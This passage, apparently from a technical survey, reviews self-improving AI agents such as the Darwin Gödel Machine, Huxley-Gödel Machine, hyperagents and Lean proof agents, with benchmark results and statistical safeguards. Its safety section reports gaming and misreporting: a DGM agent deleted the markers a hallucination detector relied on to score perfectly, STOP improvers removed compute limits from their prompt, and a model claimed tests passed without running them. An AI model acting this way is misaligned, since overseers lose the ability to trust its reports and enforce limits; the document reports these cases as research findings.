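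The claim becomes precise once we choose a list of tasks. Suppose the current prompt solves 200 of 500 tasks and the new one solves 210. If the model's output is repeatable, running both versions is a finite calculation that proves the new prompt does better on the list. Moser and colleagues prove a more general result: given a limit on running time and a known, finite list of proposals, a program can run them all and reliably find one with a higher bounded score, if there is one. But the machine's future reward depends on task 501, and only an axiom can connect that task with the first 500. The programmer has to supply this axiom, and more proof search will not establish whether it is true.

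| Rewrite | What the machine would have to prove | Can a programmer state it? |
|---|---|---|
| A faster subroutine | The results stay the same, and the time saved exceeds the cost of switching | Yes, with an exact model of the hardware |
| A new proof checker | It accepts only what the old checker could prove | Yes |
| A new order of steps in an agent's workflow | Every step receives the kind of input it requires | Yes, with assumptions about the language model's answers |
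| A new prompt or tool, judged on a fixed list of tasks | It solves more of the listed tasks | Yes, but the proof may consist of running them |
| A new prompt or tool, judged on future work | It earns a higher expected reward on unseen tasks | Only with axioms about those tasks and about the model |
| A prompt for "better" programming | Nobody has fixed the meaning of "better" | No |

Even in the first two rows, these conditions are only part of the target theorem, which must also account for what the machine could gain by waiting, but a programmer can at least write down the missing part. In the last two rows, the machine lacks knowledge of the world or of the user's wishes, and proving the Riemann hypothesis would not supply it. The claim by Zhang, Hu and colleagues therefore holds for the changes they had in mind, to the prompts, tools and workflows of language-model agents, but it is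 too broad if it includes ordinary program optimisation.

### Proof checkers inside self-modifying systems

Several systems from 2026 combine self-modification with machine-checked proof. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) built agents that prove theorems in Lean and rewrite their own code. An agent can change its prompts, tools and whole method of working, including the part that proposes further changes. It cannot change the trusted runtime, which checks proofs, calculates scores and manages the benchmark.

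The first agent wrote one proof, checked it once and stopped. In each of 15 generations, the system produced up to three new agents and tested them on 76 tasks, ranging from one-step lemmas to problems from the Putnam competition. Agents with high scores and few descendants were more likely to become parents. If the best agent solved more than 30% of the tasks, the system could replace up to six tasks that every agent in that generation had solved. The replacements came from the next level of difficulty only if the best agent had solved at least 70% of the tasks at the current level.

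Li and colleagues assumed that an agent might try to fake its results, so the runtime ignores the agent's report of success and rechecks each proof. It rejects "sorry", which Lean users write in place of a missing proof, and it reverts or rejects any change to the verifier's files.

To measure progress, Li and colleagues tested selected agents on 244 separate problems from miniF2F, a collection of formalised competition problems.

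| Agent | Problems solved | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 31 | 12.7% |
| Generation 2 | 95 | 38.9% |
| Generation 9 | 29 | 11.9% |
| Generation 13 | 99 | 40.6% |
| Generation 15 | 110 | 45.1% |
| Best agent from a run with an unchanging benchmark | 78 | 32.0% |

These figures come from one run of each kind, so the size of the advantage over the unchanging benchmark is uncertain. Goedel-Architect, a hand-designed system, solves 99.2% of the same problems using a different language model.

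Lean guarantees that each of the 110 solutions is a correct proof, but it guarantees nothing about the rewrites. The system tests a new agent once its code runs properly, and uses test scores to choose parents. The agent from generation 9 did slightly worse on the separate problems than the first agent, although every proof that counted towards its score was valid.

The value of the rewrites would also be hard to predict from the code. Many of the useful ones added tools for checking that a lemma exists before the agent cites it, because language models often invent names. Versions that gave the agent many chances to repair a failed proof could still score poorly. One with up to ten attempts solved only 36.8% of its benchmark tasks, and another with twelve solved 26.3%. Long error histories could make the model run out of time or break off its answer. A target theorem would have to cover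 this behaviour. Even at the setting meant to make its answers repeatable, the model gave varying results on borderline problems, so an axiom that the same input always produces the same output would have been false.

*Second-Order Problem Solving for Recursive Self-Improvement in Formal Verification* (2026) describes a similar division. An inner loop uses compiler errors to repair a particular proof or program annotation, and an outer loop edits the workflow that runs the inner one. If the compiler reports an unknown name, the model may have failed to write a definition, or the workflow may have discarded it before compilation. The outer loop can test the second explanation by restoring the definition and compiling again, then repair the workflow for all later tasks. The compiler checks the individual proofs, but the system adopts a workflow edit if it passes tests on a development benchmark.

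In *Lean4Agent* (2026), Lean also checks the agent's workflow itself. Before deployment, Lean verifies a formal specification of the workflow under stated assumptions. After a run, the system uses Lean, external programs and a language model acting as judge to look for the step that violated the specification. Its LeanEvolve component then uses a language model and the verification results to revise the workflow. The proof before deployment can rule out a badly connected workflow, but it does not establish that a revised workflow will solve more tasks, because an agent can follow every step of its specification and still write bad code.

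Con-leche, a new checker for Lean, is the nearest thing to a Gödel machine's rewrite of its own proof checker. In 2026 AI systems became very good at finding bugs in Lean's proof-checking kernel. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls the worry that AI agents might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, but had not seen an agent do this without being asked. Breitner first tried to build a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran. This was too slow, partly because constructing the justifications required extra work.

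Breitner then supervised Claude, Anthropic's AI model, as it wrote con-leche and a single proof that covers every run. de Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche cannot accept a contradiction if that set theory is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked the proof and thus approved an AI-written successor, much as Schmidhuber imagined.

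But the proof covers only con-leche's soundness. Its speed was measured, and on all of Mathlib it executes 0.69 times as many instructions as the official kernel. A Gödel machine would also have to prove that the new checker was worth switching to. Here people made that decision, and they kept the old kernel as well. The soundness proof also doesn't cover the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. To guard against compiler bugs, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another language, Rust, and to prove that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. De Moura considers it very unlikely that both compilers contain the same bug, but no one has proved that they don't.

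## The empirical case: the Darwin Gödel Machine

Nobody can state a provable target theorem that a new prompt or tool will improve a coding agent's future work. A programmer can still try the change and measure its effect, keeping the old version in case the results are bad. Schmidhuber built self-modifying programs on this principle before he proposed the Gödel machine, and the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) applies it to agents that run on language models.

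### The success-story algorithm

Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm of the 1990s lets a learner change its own policy, but undoes any change that is not followed by faster reward. Before each change, the learner saves its old settings on a stack. At each checkpoint, the algorithm compares the average reward per step since the most recent surviving change with the average since the change before that. If the more recent average is not higher, the algorithm restores the saved settings and repeats the comparison for the previous surviving change. For the oldest change, it compares the average since that change with the average since the learner started.

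Let R(t) be the total reward up to the checkpoint at time t, and let t₁, t₂ and so on be the times of the surviving changes. After the checkpoint, these changes always satisfy

R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t₁))/(t − t₁) < (R(t) − R(t₂))/(t − t₂) < ...

Suppose a learner changes itself at steps 100 and 200 and reaches a checkpoint at step 300. It has earned 10 units by step 100, 30 by step 200 and 45 by step 300.

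| Counting from | Reward since then | Steps since then | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The start | 45 | 300 | 0.150 |
| The change at step 100 | 35 | 200 | 0.175 |
| The change at step 200 | 15 | 100 | 0.150 |

Rewards have come more slowly since step 200 than since step 100, so the algorithm undoes the change made at step 200. It keeps the change made at step 100 because the reward rate since then, 0.175, is higher than the lifetime average of 0.150.

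The algorithm credits a change with all later rewards, including those that followed further changes, so it can keep a change because it made later improvements possible. Time is counted without resets, and time spent on learning lowers the average reward. The algorithm therefore measures afterwards the kind of long-term effect that a Gödel machine has to prove in advance.

Schmidhuber and colleagues tested the algorithm on a learner whose programs consisted of simple arithmetic instructions and one instruction that made other instructions more probable. The learner could thus change the probabilities that determined its own future changes. Its tasks began with computing x + y and ended with (x + y − z)⁸. After about 10⁸ trials it solved the hardest task almost perfectly, whereas random search would have needed about 10¹⁷. The algorithm accounts for only part of this difference, because the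 learner also had easier tasks to learn from and random search would not have. The learner made about 500,000 changes to itself, but only about 200 remained at the end.

The algorithm judges each change from a single history. If rewards rise by luck, it keeps a useless change until a later checkpoint shows that the change didn't help. The learner can also influence when the next checkpoint comes, which helps when rewards arrive late but can also keep a bad change in place for a while. Schmidhuber and colleagues do not claim that the algorithm finds the best policy, and they give no bound on how fast it improves.

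Schmidhuber (2011), in *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm*, called the algorithm "a very simple but general method waiting to be re-discovered". *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, explains that the idea took so long to spread because earlier systems had to search through assembly-like code or the raw weights of neural networks. A language model can propose plausible changes to ordinary code, which leaves far fewer candidates to test.

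### STOP, Gödel Agent and SICA

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a short program that asks a language model for improved versions of some code and returns the highest-scoring one. They then ran this "improver" on its own code, scoring each new version by how well it improved solutions to other problems. Average results rose over one to three rounds with GPT-4 but fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. One improved version also did better than the original on five tasks it had not trained on, raising the score on a logic problem to 75.1%, compared with 21.2% for the original. Zelikman and colleagues do not call this full recursive self-improvement, because the language model does not change.

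*Gödel Agent* (2024) describes an agent that can modify its own logic while running. Its designers tested it on language and mathematics questions, not on software engineering. They warn that an agent that keeps making itself more complex may eventually be unable to understand its own code.

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, built SICA, in which the best agent so far always writes the next one. Half of an agent's score depends on how many tasks it solves, a quarter on cost and a quarter on speed. Over 15 iterations, which cost about $7,000, the share of 50 SWE-bench Verified problems solved rose from 17% to 53%. Each problem is a bug report or feature request from a Python project, and the agent has to change the project's code so that hidden tests pass. Progress was uneven, with 27% solved at iteration 13 and 53% at iteration 14.

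### How the DGM makes a new agent

Zhang and colleagues, who work at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI, start each DGM run with one simple coding agent. It consists of a foundation model and a scaffold, which is the code around the model, including its prompts, tools and workflow. The first agent has only two tools. One runs commands, and the other views or overwrites whole files. Each iteration then adds one new agent:

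1. The DGM chooses a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a feature request.
3. The parent carries out this request on its own code. The result is the child.
4. The DGM tests the child on coding tasks.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it enters the archive. Otherwise, the DGM discards it.

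The child does not need a higher score than its parent to enter the archive. Its score affects only how much testing it gets and how likely it is to become a parent. If an agent has solved a share α of its tasks and has n children that can edit code, its weight in the draw is

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n).

With four agents in the archive, the draw might look like this:

| Tasks solved | Working children | Weight | Chance of becoming the parent |
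|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.500 | 64% |
| 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 13% |
| 40% | 1 | 0.134 | 17% |
| 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 6% |

The agent that solves 40% of its tasks is more likely to become the parent than the one that solves 50% but already has four children. Even the weakest agent can be chosen. Only an agent with a perfect score is excluded, because it would have nothing left to improve.

Tests are expensive, so the DGM reserves the longer ones for promising agents. On SWE-bench Verified, every child agent first attempts 10 tasks, and those that show they can edit code attempt another 50. If an agent solves more than 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive, it attempts 140 more, for a total of 200. The other benchmark, Polyglot, contains programming exercises in languages such as C++, Rust, Java and Python. Agents that solve more than 40% of its first 10 tasks move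 on to a set of 50.

An agent can rewrite its prompts, tools and workflow, but not the foundation model, the benchmark, or the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. In principle, an agent that writes Python could also write a program to train a new foundation model. Zhang and colleagues left this for future work because it requires so much computation.

### Results after 80 iterations

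In the 2025 experiments, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet made all the edits and attempted the SWE-bench tasks, while OpenAI's o3-mini attempted the Polyglot tasks. After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the first agent. On the 50 Polyglot tasks, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. Zhang and colleagues then ran the first and best agents on the full Polyglot benchmark, where the first scored 14.2% and the best scored 30.7%.

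The DGM experiments also included three reduced versions of the system. In one, the first agent made every edit, so improvements to later agents could not help with further editing. Another had no archive and always used the newest working agent as the parent. The third, a greedy version, always chose the highest-scoring agent as the parent, as SICA does.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
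|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any edits | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| First agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Greedy choice of parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |

Without an archive, one bad edit damages the agent that has to make the next edit, and the run made almost no progress.

The full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Running an agent on 60 tasks cost about $350 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Since 51.3% of the children could still edit code, about 41 of the 80 would have attempted all 60 tasks, which would have cost more than $14,000 in total. Most of the money therefore probably went on testing agents rather than writing them. With o3-mini, running an agent on 60 Polyglot tasks cost about $5.

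### Six edits and some useful failures

The best SWE-bench agent came from a chain of six edits to the first agent:

- It rejects a solution that is empty or changes only test files, and tries again.
- It can view a chosen range of lines instead of a whole file.
- It replaces one exact passage of text instead of overwriting the file.
- It summarises the earlier part of a conversation that has become too long for the model.
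- It writes up to three candidate solutions, runs the project's existing tests on each, and asks a model to choose among them.
- It shows the model its earlier attempts and their test results, and asks for a choice only when the best candidates have the same test score.

The best Polyglot agent also makes up to three attempts and learns from failed tests. Its editing tool can insert text and undo changes.

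These are sensible improvements that an experienced programmer might also make, but their order and exact form are harder to plan. Agents 6 and 24 in the SWE-bench run both gained a tool for making small edits. Agent 6 kept the old editing command and added options for changing lines or smaller pieces of text, and it scored 23.3%. Agent 24 replaced the old command with one that swaps an exact passage for another, and it scored 40.5%. A system that evaluated the idea by its first version might have abandoned it.

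Weaker agents also contributed to later gains. In the line that led to the best SWE-bench agent, the score fell below the parent's at iterations 4 and 56. The DGM kept both agents, and their descendants eventually did better than any earlier agent. A rule that kept only improvements would have discarded both and never produced those descendants. The greedy version had the same archive but always chose a parent with the highest score, and it finished about 10 points lower on SWE-bench than the DGM.

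### How reliable the comparison is

Zhang and colleagues ran the full DGM three times on Polyglot, and it scored 40.7% on average, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The two stronger reduced versions scored well below this, at 28% and 30%, though each has only a single reported score. On SWE-bench they report one run of each version, so the size of the DGM's lead there is uncertain. Every version ran for the same number of iterations, but the full DGM cost more than twice as much as the versions without an archive or without improved editors, which cost about $10,000 each.

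Another problem is that the best agent is chosen and scored on the same tasks. Suppose 40 agents are equally good, each with a 30% chance of solving any task. On 60 tasks, the luckiest would typically score about 43%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the first agent did about as well as on the 50 tasks used for selection, but the best agent's score fell from 38.0% to 30.7%, so the gain shrank from 24 points to 16.5. Luck may explain part of the difference, and the edits may also have suited the 50 tasks especially well. Since the full benchmark includes those 50 tasks, the gain on new tasks alone was probably a little smaller.

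Zhang and colleagues did not repeat this check on the rest of SWE-bench Verified. Their 200 tasks come from only three Python projects, Django, Sphinx and Astropy, most of them from Django. The 30-point gain is too large to be mainly luck, but the 50.0% score may be somewhat too high.

The diagnosis step might also have leaked answers. The prompt for o1 included the benchmark's private tests for the failed task, which the agent never sees while solving it. An agent could have gained points by storing solutions in its code. Zhang and colleagues instructed o1 to propose only general improvements, and they found no stored solutions when they read the logs and edits. The six edits on SWE-bench contain nothing specific to Django or any other project.

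Tests on other tasks are better evidence that the improvements are general. The agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent from the Polyglot run. The Polyglot agent did only a little better on SWE-bench than the initial agent, scoring 24.5% compared with 20.0%. Another DGM run used only Python tasks from Polyglot, and its best agent did about as well in the other languages as the agent from a run that used all the languages.

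The reduced versions also show how much of the gain depends on better agents making better edits, which is self-improvement in the strict sense. When the first agent made every edit, scores still rose by 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 30 and 24 in the full DGM. Better editors can therefore account for about 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot. A more direct sign that the editors improved is that 51.3% of new agents in the full DGM could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the first agent made every edit. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that does better on coding benchmarks will also be better at modifying itself. These figures support that assumption but do not measure how useful each agent's edits were.

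### How much comes from the scaffold and how much from the model

Zhang and colleagues also put other foundation models into the first and best scaffolds.

| Benchmark | Model | First scaffold | Best scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the run) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, full | o3-mini (used in the run) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
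| Polyglot, full | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, full | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

On SWE-bench, the scaffold makes a large difference. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor in the first scaffold, but almost 10 points better in the best one. The benchmark's tasks require agents to find and change a few lines in large projects, so a tool that can only overwrite whole files seriously handicaps any model.

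The results are much less favourable to the DGM on Polyglot, where most tasks require writing one file from scratch. The best scaffold more than doubled o3-mini's score but added only about one point for each Claude model, which could easily be random variation. Just replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the first scaffold raised the score to 32.0%, which is higher than the score achieved by 80 iterations of self-editing. These figures hardly support Zhang and colleagues' description of the Polyglot improvements as general across models.

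On the same 200 SWE-bench tasks, the open-source agent OpenHands scored 51.0% with the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The DGM started from a deliberately poor design and roughly matched this good human-designed agent. On Polyglot, its best agent scored far higher than Aider, an agent that human programmers had developed and tested on this benchmark for more than a year.

Part of the gain may come from doing more work on each task. Generating three candidate solutions costs more than generating one, and Zhang and colleagues confirm that the better agents were more expensive to run, although some expensive agents did worse than cheap ones. None of the reduced versions measured how well the first agent would do with several attempts per task. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) cites later research in which automatically evolved scaffolds overfitted badly and sometimes did no better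 than simple repeated attempts.

Zhou's own experiments show where a scaffold stops helping. Zhou let a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview, rewrite its scaffold for a set of text-based games while the model itself stayed unchanged. Scores rose by 15 to 39 points on four games of moderate difficulty but did not improve on NetHack, which was too hard for the model. Robeyns and colleagues also found little improvement when they ran SICA on mathematics and science questions that o3-mini could already answer well on its own. They suspect that added reasoning steps sometimes disrupted the model's own reasoning.

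The DGM's scores are low by the standards of December 2026. Its version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from October 2024, and AI companies have since released several generations of much stronger models. Even in April 2025, when Zhang and colleagues compared the DGM with other agents, the best closed-source agents scored higher on SWE-bench. A score of 50% therefore does not show what a self-editing agent could achieve now. The differences between the full DGM and its reduced versions are more informative, because they all used the same models. Stronger models may make many of the DGM's discoveries unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues accept that newer models can manage with simpler scaffolds on existing coding benchmarks, but they expect external memory, advanced tools and parallel workflows to remain useful for harder work.

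### Safety measures and a false perfect score

Zhang and colleagues ran all agents in isolated sandboxes with strict time limits and limited network access. Agents could change their own Python code but not the host system. The archive recorded where every edit came from, and the researchers monitored the agents' scores and code changes. They found no harmful or malicious behaviour in the coding experiments.

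These precautions limit the damage an agent can do but do not affect how the DGM selects parents. If a benchmark does not measure safety, an unsafe edit that raises the score makes an agent more likely to become a parent, and its descendants inherit the edit. Zhang and colleagues warn that the process could amplify such faults over many generations. Zelikman and colleagues had already seen a mild example with STOP. When they wrote limits on computing time and model use into the improver's prompt, later versions removed them. The researchers then moved the limits into the scoring program, which the improver could not edit.

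In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the DGM to reduce hallucinated tool use. With very long inputs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without using the tool. In one case, its output listed six tests as passed, although it had not run any. To detect this, the researchers had the software mark every real tool call. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the call was invented. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks and could score up to 2 points, for avoiding invented calls and for using its tools.

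The run lasted 150 iterations. One line of agents first improved its records of tool use, then tried various remedies, such as deleting invented results from the model's output. The best agent in this line, number 96, scored 1.67 and had made real progress. Agent 114 reached a perfect 2.0 after only two edits by removing the markers on which the detector relied, although it had been instructed not to change them. This did not solve the problem, because the model could still invent tool results and the detector could no longer identify them.

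The agents could not see the detector's code while editing themselves. Zhang and colleagues report that this kind of cheating was more common when agents could see the code. Hiding it therefore reduced the cheating but did not prevent it, and a person had to read the edit to discover what agent 114 had done.

A Gödel machine whose utility function was the detector's score could have made the same edit, like the robot that holds down its own reward switch. The DGM's estimate of the score can also be wrong, because three tasks are a small sample.

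### What the DGM keeps of the Gödel machine

The DGM differs from a Gödel machine in most respects, but it too can change the code that makes its next changes. An improvement in an agent's editing tool, for example, can help with every later edit.

| | Gödel machine | DGM |
|---|---|---|
| What can change | All software, including the proof searcher and the rule for accepting rewrites | The agent's prompts, tools and workflow |
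| What is fixed | The hardware | The foundation models, the benchmark, the archive and the choice of parents |
| Condition for a rewrite | A proof that switching now is better than continuing to search | The new agent runs and can still edit code |
| Role of test results | Evidence that a proof can use | They decide which agents are likely to become parents |
| Guarantee | Global optimality, given sound axioms | None |
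| After a bad rewrite | The old software may be gone | Earlier agents are still in the archive |

The DGM has no equivalent of the Global Optimality Theorem. It never estimates whether an edit is better than continuing to search, and a high score on past tasks does not imply a high score on future ones. But it needs no axioms about how a language model behaves, and it can use changes that nobody knows how to prove beneficial. It also avoids the Löbian obstacle, because no agent has to trust a successor's proofs.

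The archive makes the lack of a guarantee much less dangerous in these experiments. A Gödel machine must prove that a change is useful before making it, whereas the DGM can create a useless agent, record a low score and go back to an earlier one. This works because the agents run in a sandbox, where their mistakes have no lasting effects. An agent that controlled a power station could not be tested by letting it fail.

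The fixed search procedure makes the DGM resemble Hutter search. Zhang and colleagues point out that the rules for choosing parents are also code, so an agent could in principle rewrite them. They did not allow this because it would require far more computation. The DGM can test a new editing tool by running one agent on 60 tasks, for about $350. It might need a complete run to find out whether a new rule for choosing parents leads to better agents. A complete run on SWE-bench took two weeks and cost $22,000. Testing 80 such rules one after another, with one run each, would take about three years and cost about $1.8 million.

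## How far test results can stand in for proof

A Gödel machine's target theorem covers all of a rewrite's effects on the machine's future rewards. The DGM relies on three assumptions instead: that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at improving itself, that the higher score is not just luck, and that the benchmark measures the ability people want. Later work has tested all three, and each holds only in part.

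### Coding scores and the ability to improve

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), including Schmidhuber, found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how well its descendants will do. They use the biological term "clade" for an agent and all its descendants. An agent's clade-metaproductivity (CMP) is the expected share of tasks solved by the agent that the search would pick from that clade when the budget runs out. An agent that solves 40% of its tasks can therefore have a higher CMP than one that solves 50%, if the search is likely to pick a better agent from its clade.

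The true CMP depends on agents that do not exist yet, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) estimates it from those that do. It adds up all the tests that the agent and its descendants have taken and calculates the share they passed. For example:

| | Agent A, with one child | Agent B, with two children |
|---|---|---|
| Own tests passed | 30 of 60 | 24 of 60 |
| Children's tests passed | 20 of 60 | 66 of 120 |
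| Estimated CMP | 50 of 120, or 42% | 90 of 180, or 50% |

The DGM would be more likely to choose A as the next parent, and HGM would be more likely to choose B. HGM draws a random number for each agent from a probability distribution based on its clade's results, then edits the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is wide when the clade has had few tests, so an agent with few test results can still be chosen.

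HGM also runs tests one at a time, mostly on agents that have done well so far. After N tests, it creates another agent only if there are no more than N^0.6 already. That allows about 55 agents after 800 tests, whereas a system that ran 60 tests on every agent could test only 13.

After the runs, Wang and colleagues checked how well each method's guide to choosing parents had predicted the highest score among an agent's descendants. They measured this with a correlation, where 1 means a perfect prediction and 0 means no linear relationship.

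| Method | Basis for the prediction | Correlation, SWE-bench | Correlation, Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGM | The agent's own score | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| SICA | The agent's own score | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| HGM | Its descendants' scores | 0.78 | 0.63 |

The correlation for HGM leaves out the branch containing the best descendant, because that descendant's own results would otherwise have helped to predict it. These correlations give more weight to predictions based on more tests. Without the weighting, HGM's lead over SICA on SWE-bench shrinks, with correlations of 0.51 and 0.44. Each figure also comes from a different tree of agents, and HGM could use the results of other descendants, which do not exist while an agent is new. The low correlations for the agents' own scores are therefore better supported than HGM's lead.

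New agents are also hard to judge without running them. In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) tried to score an edit before running it, using a formula based on the parent's score and eight numbers computed from the text of the edit. The correlation between the predicted and measured rankings was only 0.18 to 0.34.

In a direct comparison with 800 tests per method, HGM's best agent solved 56.7% of 60 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 53.3% for the DGM's and 50.0% for SICA's. HGM's lead over the DGM is two tasks, but its saving in computing time is clearer, since it used 517 CPU-hours and the DGM used 1,231. A longer HGM run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified produced an agent that also solved more unfamiliar tasks from SWE-bench Lite, 40.1% compared with 34.8% for the run's initial agent.

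### What a perfect measure of descendants would give

Wang and colleagues prove that anyone who knew every agent's true CMP could make the same choices as a Gödel machine, in a simplified setting with these assumptions:

- Only the final agent's utility counts, and the machine earns nothing during the search.
- Tests are repeatable, so an agent's expected result does not depend on when it takes a test or what happened before.
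- The machine's axioms describe the utility function completely.
- The budget is finite and known, each self-modification costs one unit, and proofs cost nothing.

In this setting the machine always holds two agents, a parent and its child. It keeps one of them, which then produces a new child, and when the budget runs out it returns one of the last two. A rejected agent never comes back, so the final agent must come from the clade of the agent just chosen. Each agent's CMP therefore equals the expected final utility of choosing it. If the parent has a CMP of 55% and the child has a CMP of 60%, choosing the child is better, even if the child's own score is lower. A Gödel machine would have to prove that this choice is better. If the two CMPs are equal, the machine keeps the parent.

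The assumptions remove much of what makes the Gödel machine's task difficult. A real Gödel machine spends part of its only life looking for proofs and cannot reset its environment after a mistake. The theorem also requires the true CMP. HGM only estimates this from the average results of existing descendants, and Wang and colleagues give no bound on the error. HGM therefore approximates a Gödel machine in what it tries to measure, but it has no version of the Global Optimality Theorem.

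### Making the improvement procedure editable

HGM chooses parents differently from the DGM, but its experiments also use coding tasks, which resemble editing an agent. An agent that became better at writing poetry would not necessarily become better at editing its own code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection and adds that the DGM never improves the procedure that studies a failed task and writes the feature request.

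Their alternative is a "hyperagent", a single program in which a task agent does the work and a meta agent rewrites the program, including its own code. The archive, the choice of parents and the tests work much as in the DGM, and in the main experiments agents cannot change them.

Zhang and colleagues tried this on two tasks other than coding. In one, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted or rejected a research paper. In the other, it writes a reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. The robot had to walk during the search, but in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible, which it can do best by jumping. The table gives the median test score over five runs.

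| System | Paper decisions predicted correctly | Robot score |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0% | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0% | 0.000 |
| DGM adapted by hand to each task | 59% | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents whose editor never changes | 0% | 0.213 |
| Full hyperagents | 71% | 0.372 |

The original DGM failed because its fixed instructions were about coding. Once a programmer adapted them, it did nearly as well as the hyperagents, and the difference was not statistically significant. The hyperagents' editable procedure therefore achieved about as much as a programmer's customisation. On Polyglot, where coding skill and editing skill overlap, hyperagents had no advantage and scored 34% on the 50 tasks used in the search, compared with 38% for the DGM.

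A separate experiment measured more directly how well meta agents improve other agents. Zhang and colleagues took meta agents from the finished runs, froze them, and gave each 50 attempts to produce a good agent for an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The best new agents typically graded 62% of the solutions correctly. The original meta agent and those from the adapted DGM typically produced no improvement. Carrying over only the old task agent added 10 percentage points, so nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent, which makes the edits. The successful meta agents had added a record of past scores and a memory of what earlier changes had done.

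This is better evidence than the DGM's rising coding scores that the ability to self-improve has itself improved, because the experiment separates the editor from the worker. But the first agent scored zero on mathematics grading because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from correcting the format. The advantage also shrank when the meta agents could keep changing. After 200 iterations, runs that started from the experienced hyperagents reached 64%, compared with 61% for runs that started from scratch, a difference that could be chance.

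### A budget for lucky results

Suppose a machine tests 100 useless rewrites, each with a 5% chance of passing. On average it will accept five. The chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. To keep that chance to at most 5%, the machine can divide the 5% equally among the 100 tests, so that each useless rewrite has only a 0.05% chance of passing.

Wu and colleagues base their Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM) on a budget of this kind. If the number of rewrites isn't known in advance, the k-th test can have an allowance of 5%/(k(k + 1)). The first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%, and the allowances never add up to more than 5%. Each test uses up its allowance whether or not the rewrite passes.

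An SGM follows these steps:

1. It proposes changes and may compare them on development data.
2. It selects one candidate and freezes it, together with the current version and the rules of the test.
3. It reserves the next allowance from the error budget.
4. It runs both versions on freshly drawn tasks and switches only if the candidate passes.

The main theorem assumes that each useless candidate has at most its allotted chance of passing, whatever happened in earlier rounds. The chance of ever accepting a useless or harmful change is then at most the sum of the allotted chances. The proof only adds up these chances, so the tests need not be independent. If the measure of utility also stays the same, there is at least a 95% chance that every accepted change is a real improvement by that measure.

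This guarantee is much weaker than the target theorem, because an SGM does not compare switching now with continuing to search, and a machine that rejected every candidate would also meet the guarantee. A candidate must not be able to change the testing software, the fresh tasks or the record of the budget, so an SGM cannot replace its own verifier as a Gödel machine can. Wu and colleagues require a separate argument for any such change.

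### What the stricter rule misses

A smaller allowance demands more evidence. For one simple test, Wu and colleagues derive a number of tasks that is always sufficient:

n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))².

Here μ is the true gain, α is the allowed probability of a false acceptance and β is the probability of missing the improvement. Suppose a rewrite solves 5 percentage points more tasks (μ = 0.05) and the machine should have an 80% chance of detecting this (β = 0.2). It needs about 7,200 tasks if α is 5%, and about 13,000 if α is 0.05%. At the DGM's cost of $350 for 60 tasks, running the candidate on 13,000 would cost about $76,000, and the current version would have to attempt them as well. More efficient tests need fewer tasks, but SWE-bench Verified has only 500.

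In the first experiment, the machine chose settings for a program that calculates integrals numerically, over 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. With a quick check on eight tasks per candidate, 76.5% of runs accepted at least one change that was not an improvement. No SGM run accepted such a change, and SGM's final success rate was slightly higher, at 77.7% compared with 75.8%, but it needed 8.9 times as many evaluations. An ordinary 5% test for each candidate also let through no such changes and needed slightly fewer evaluations than SGM. The benefit in this experiment therefore came from testing candidates properly, and the shared budget added nothing.

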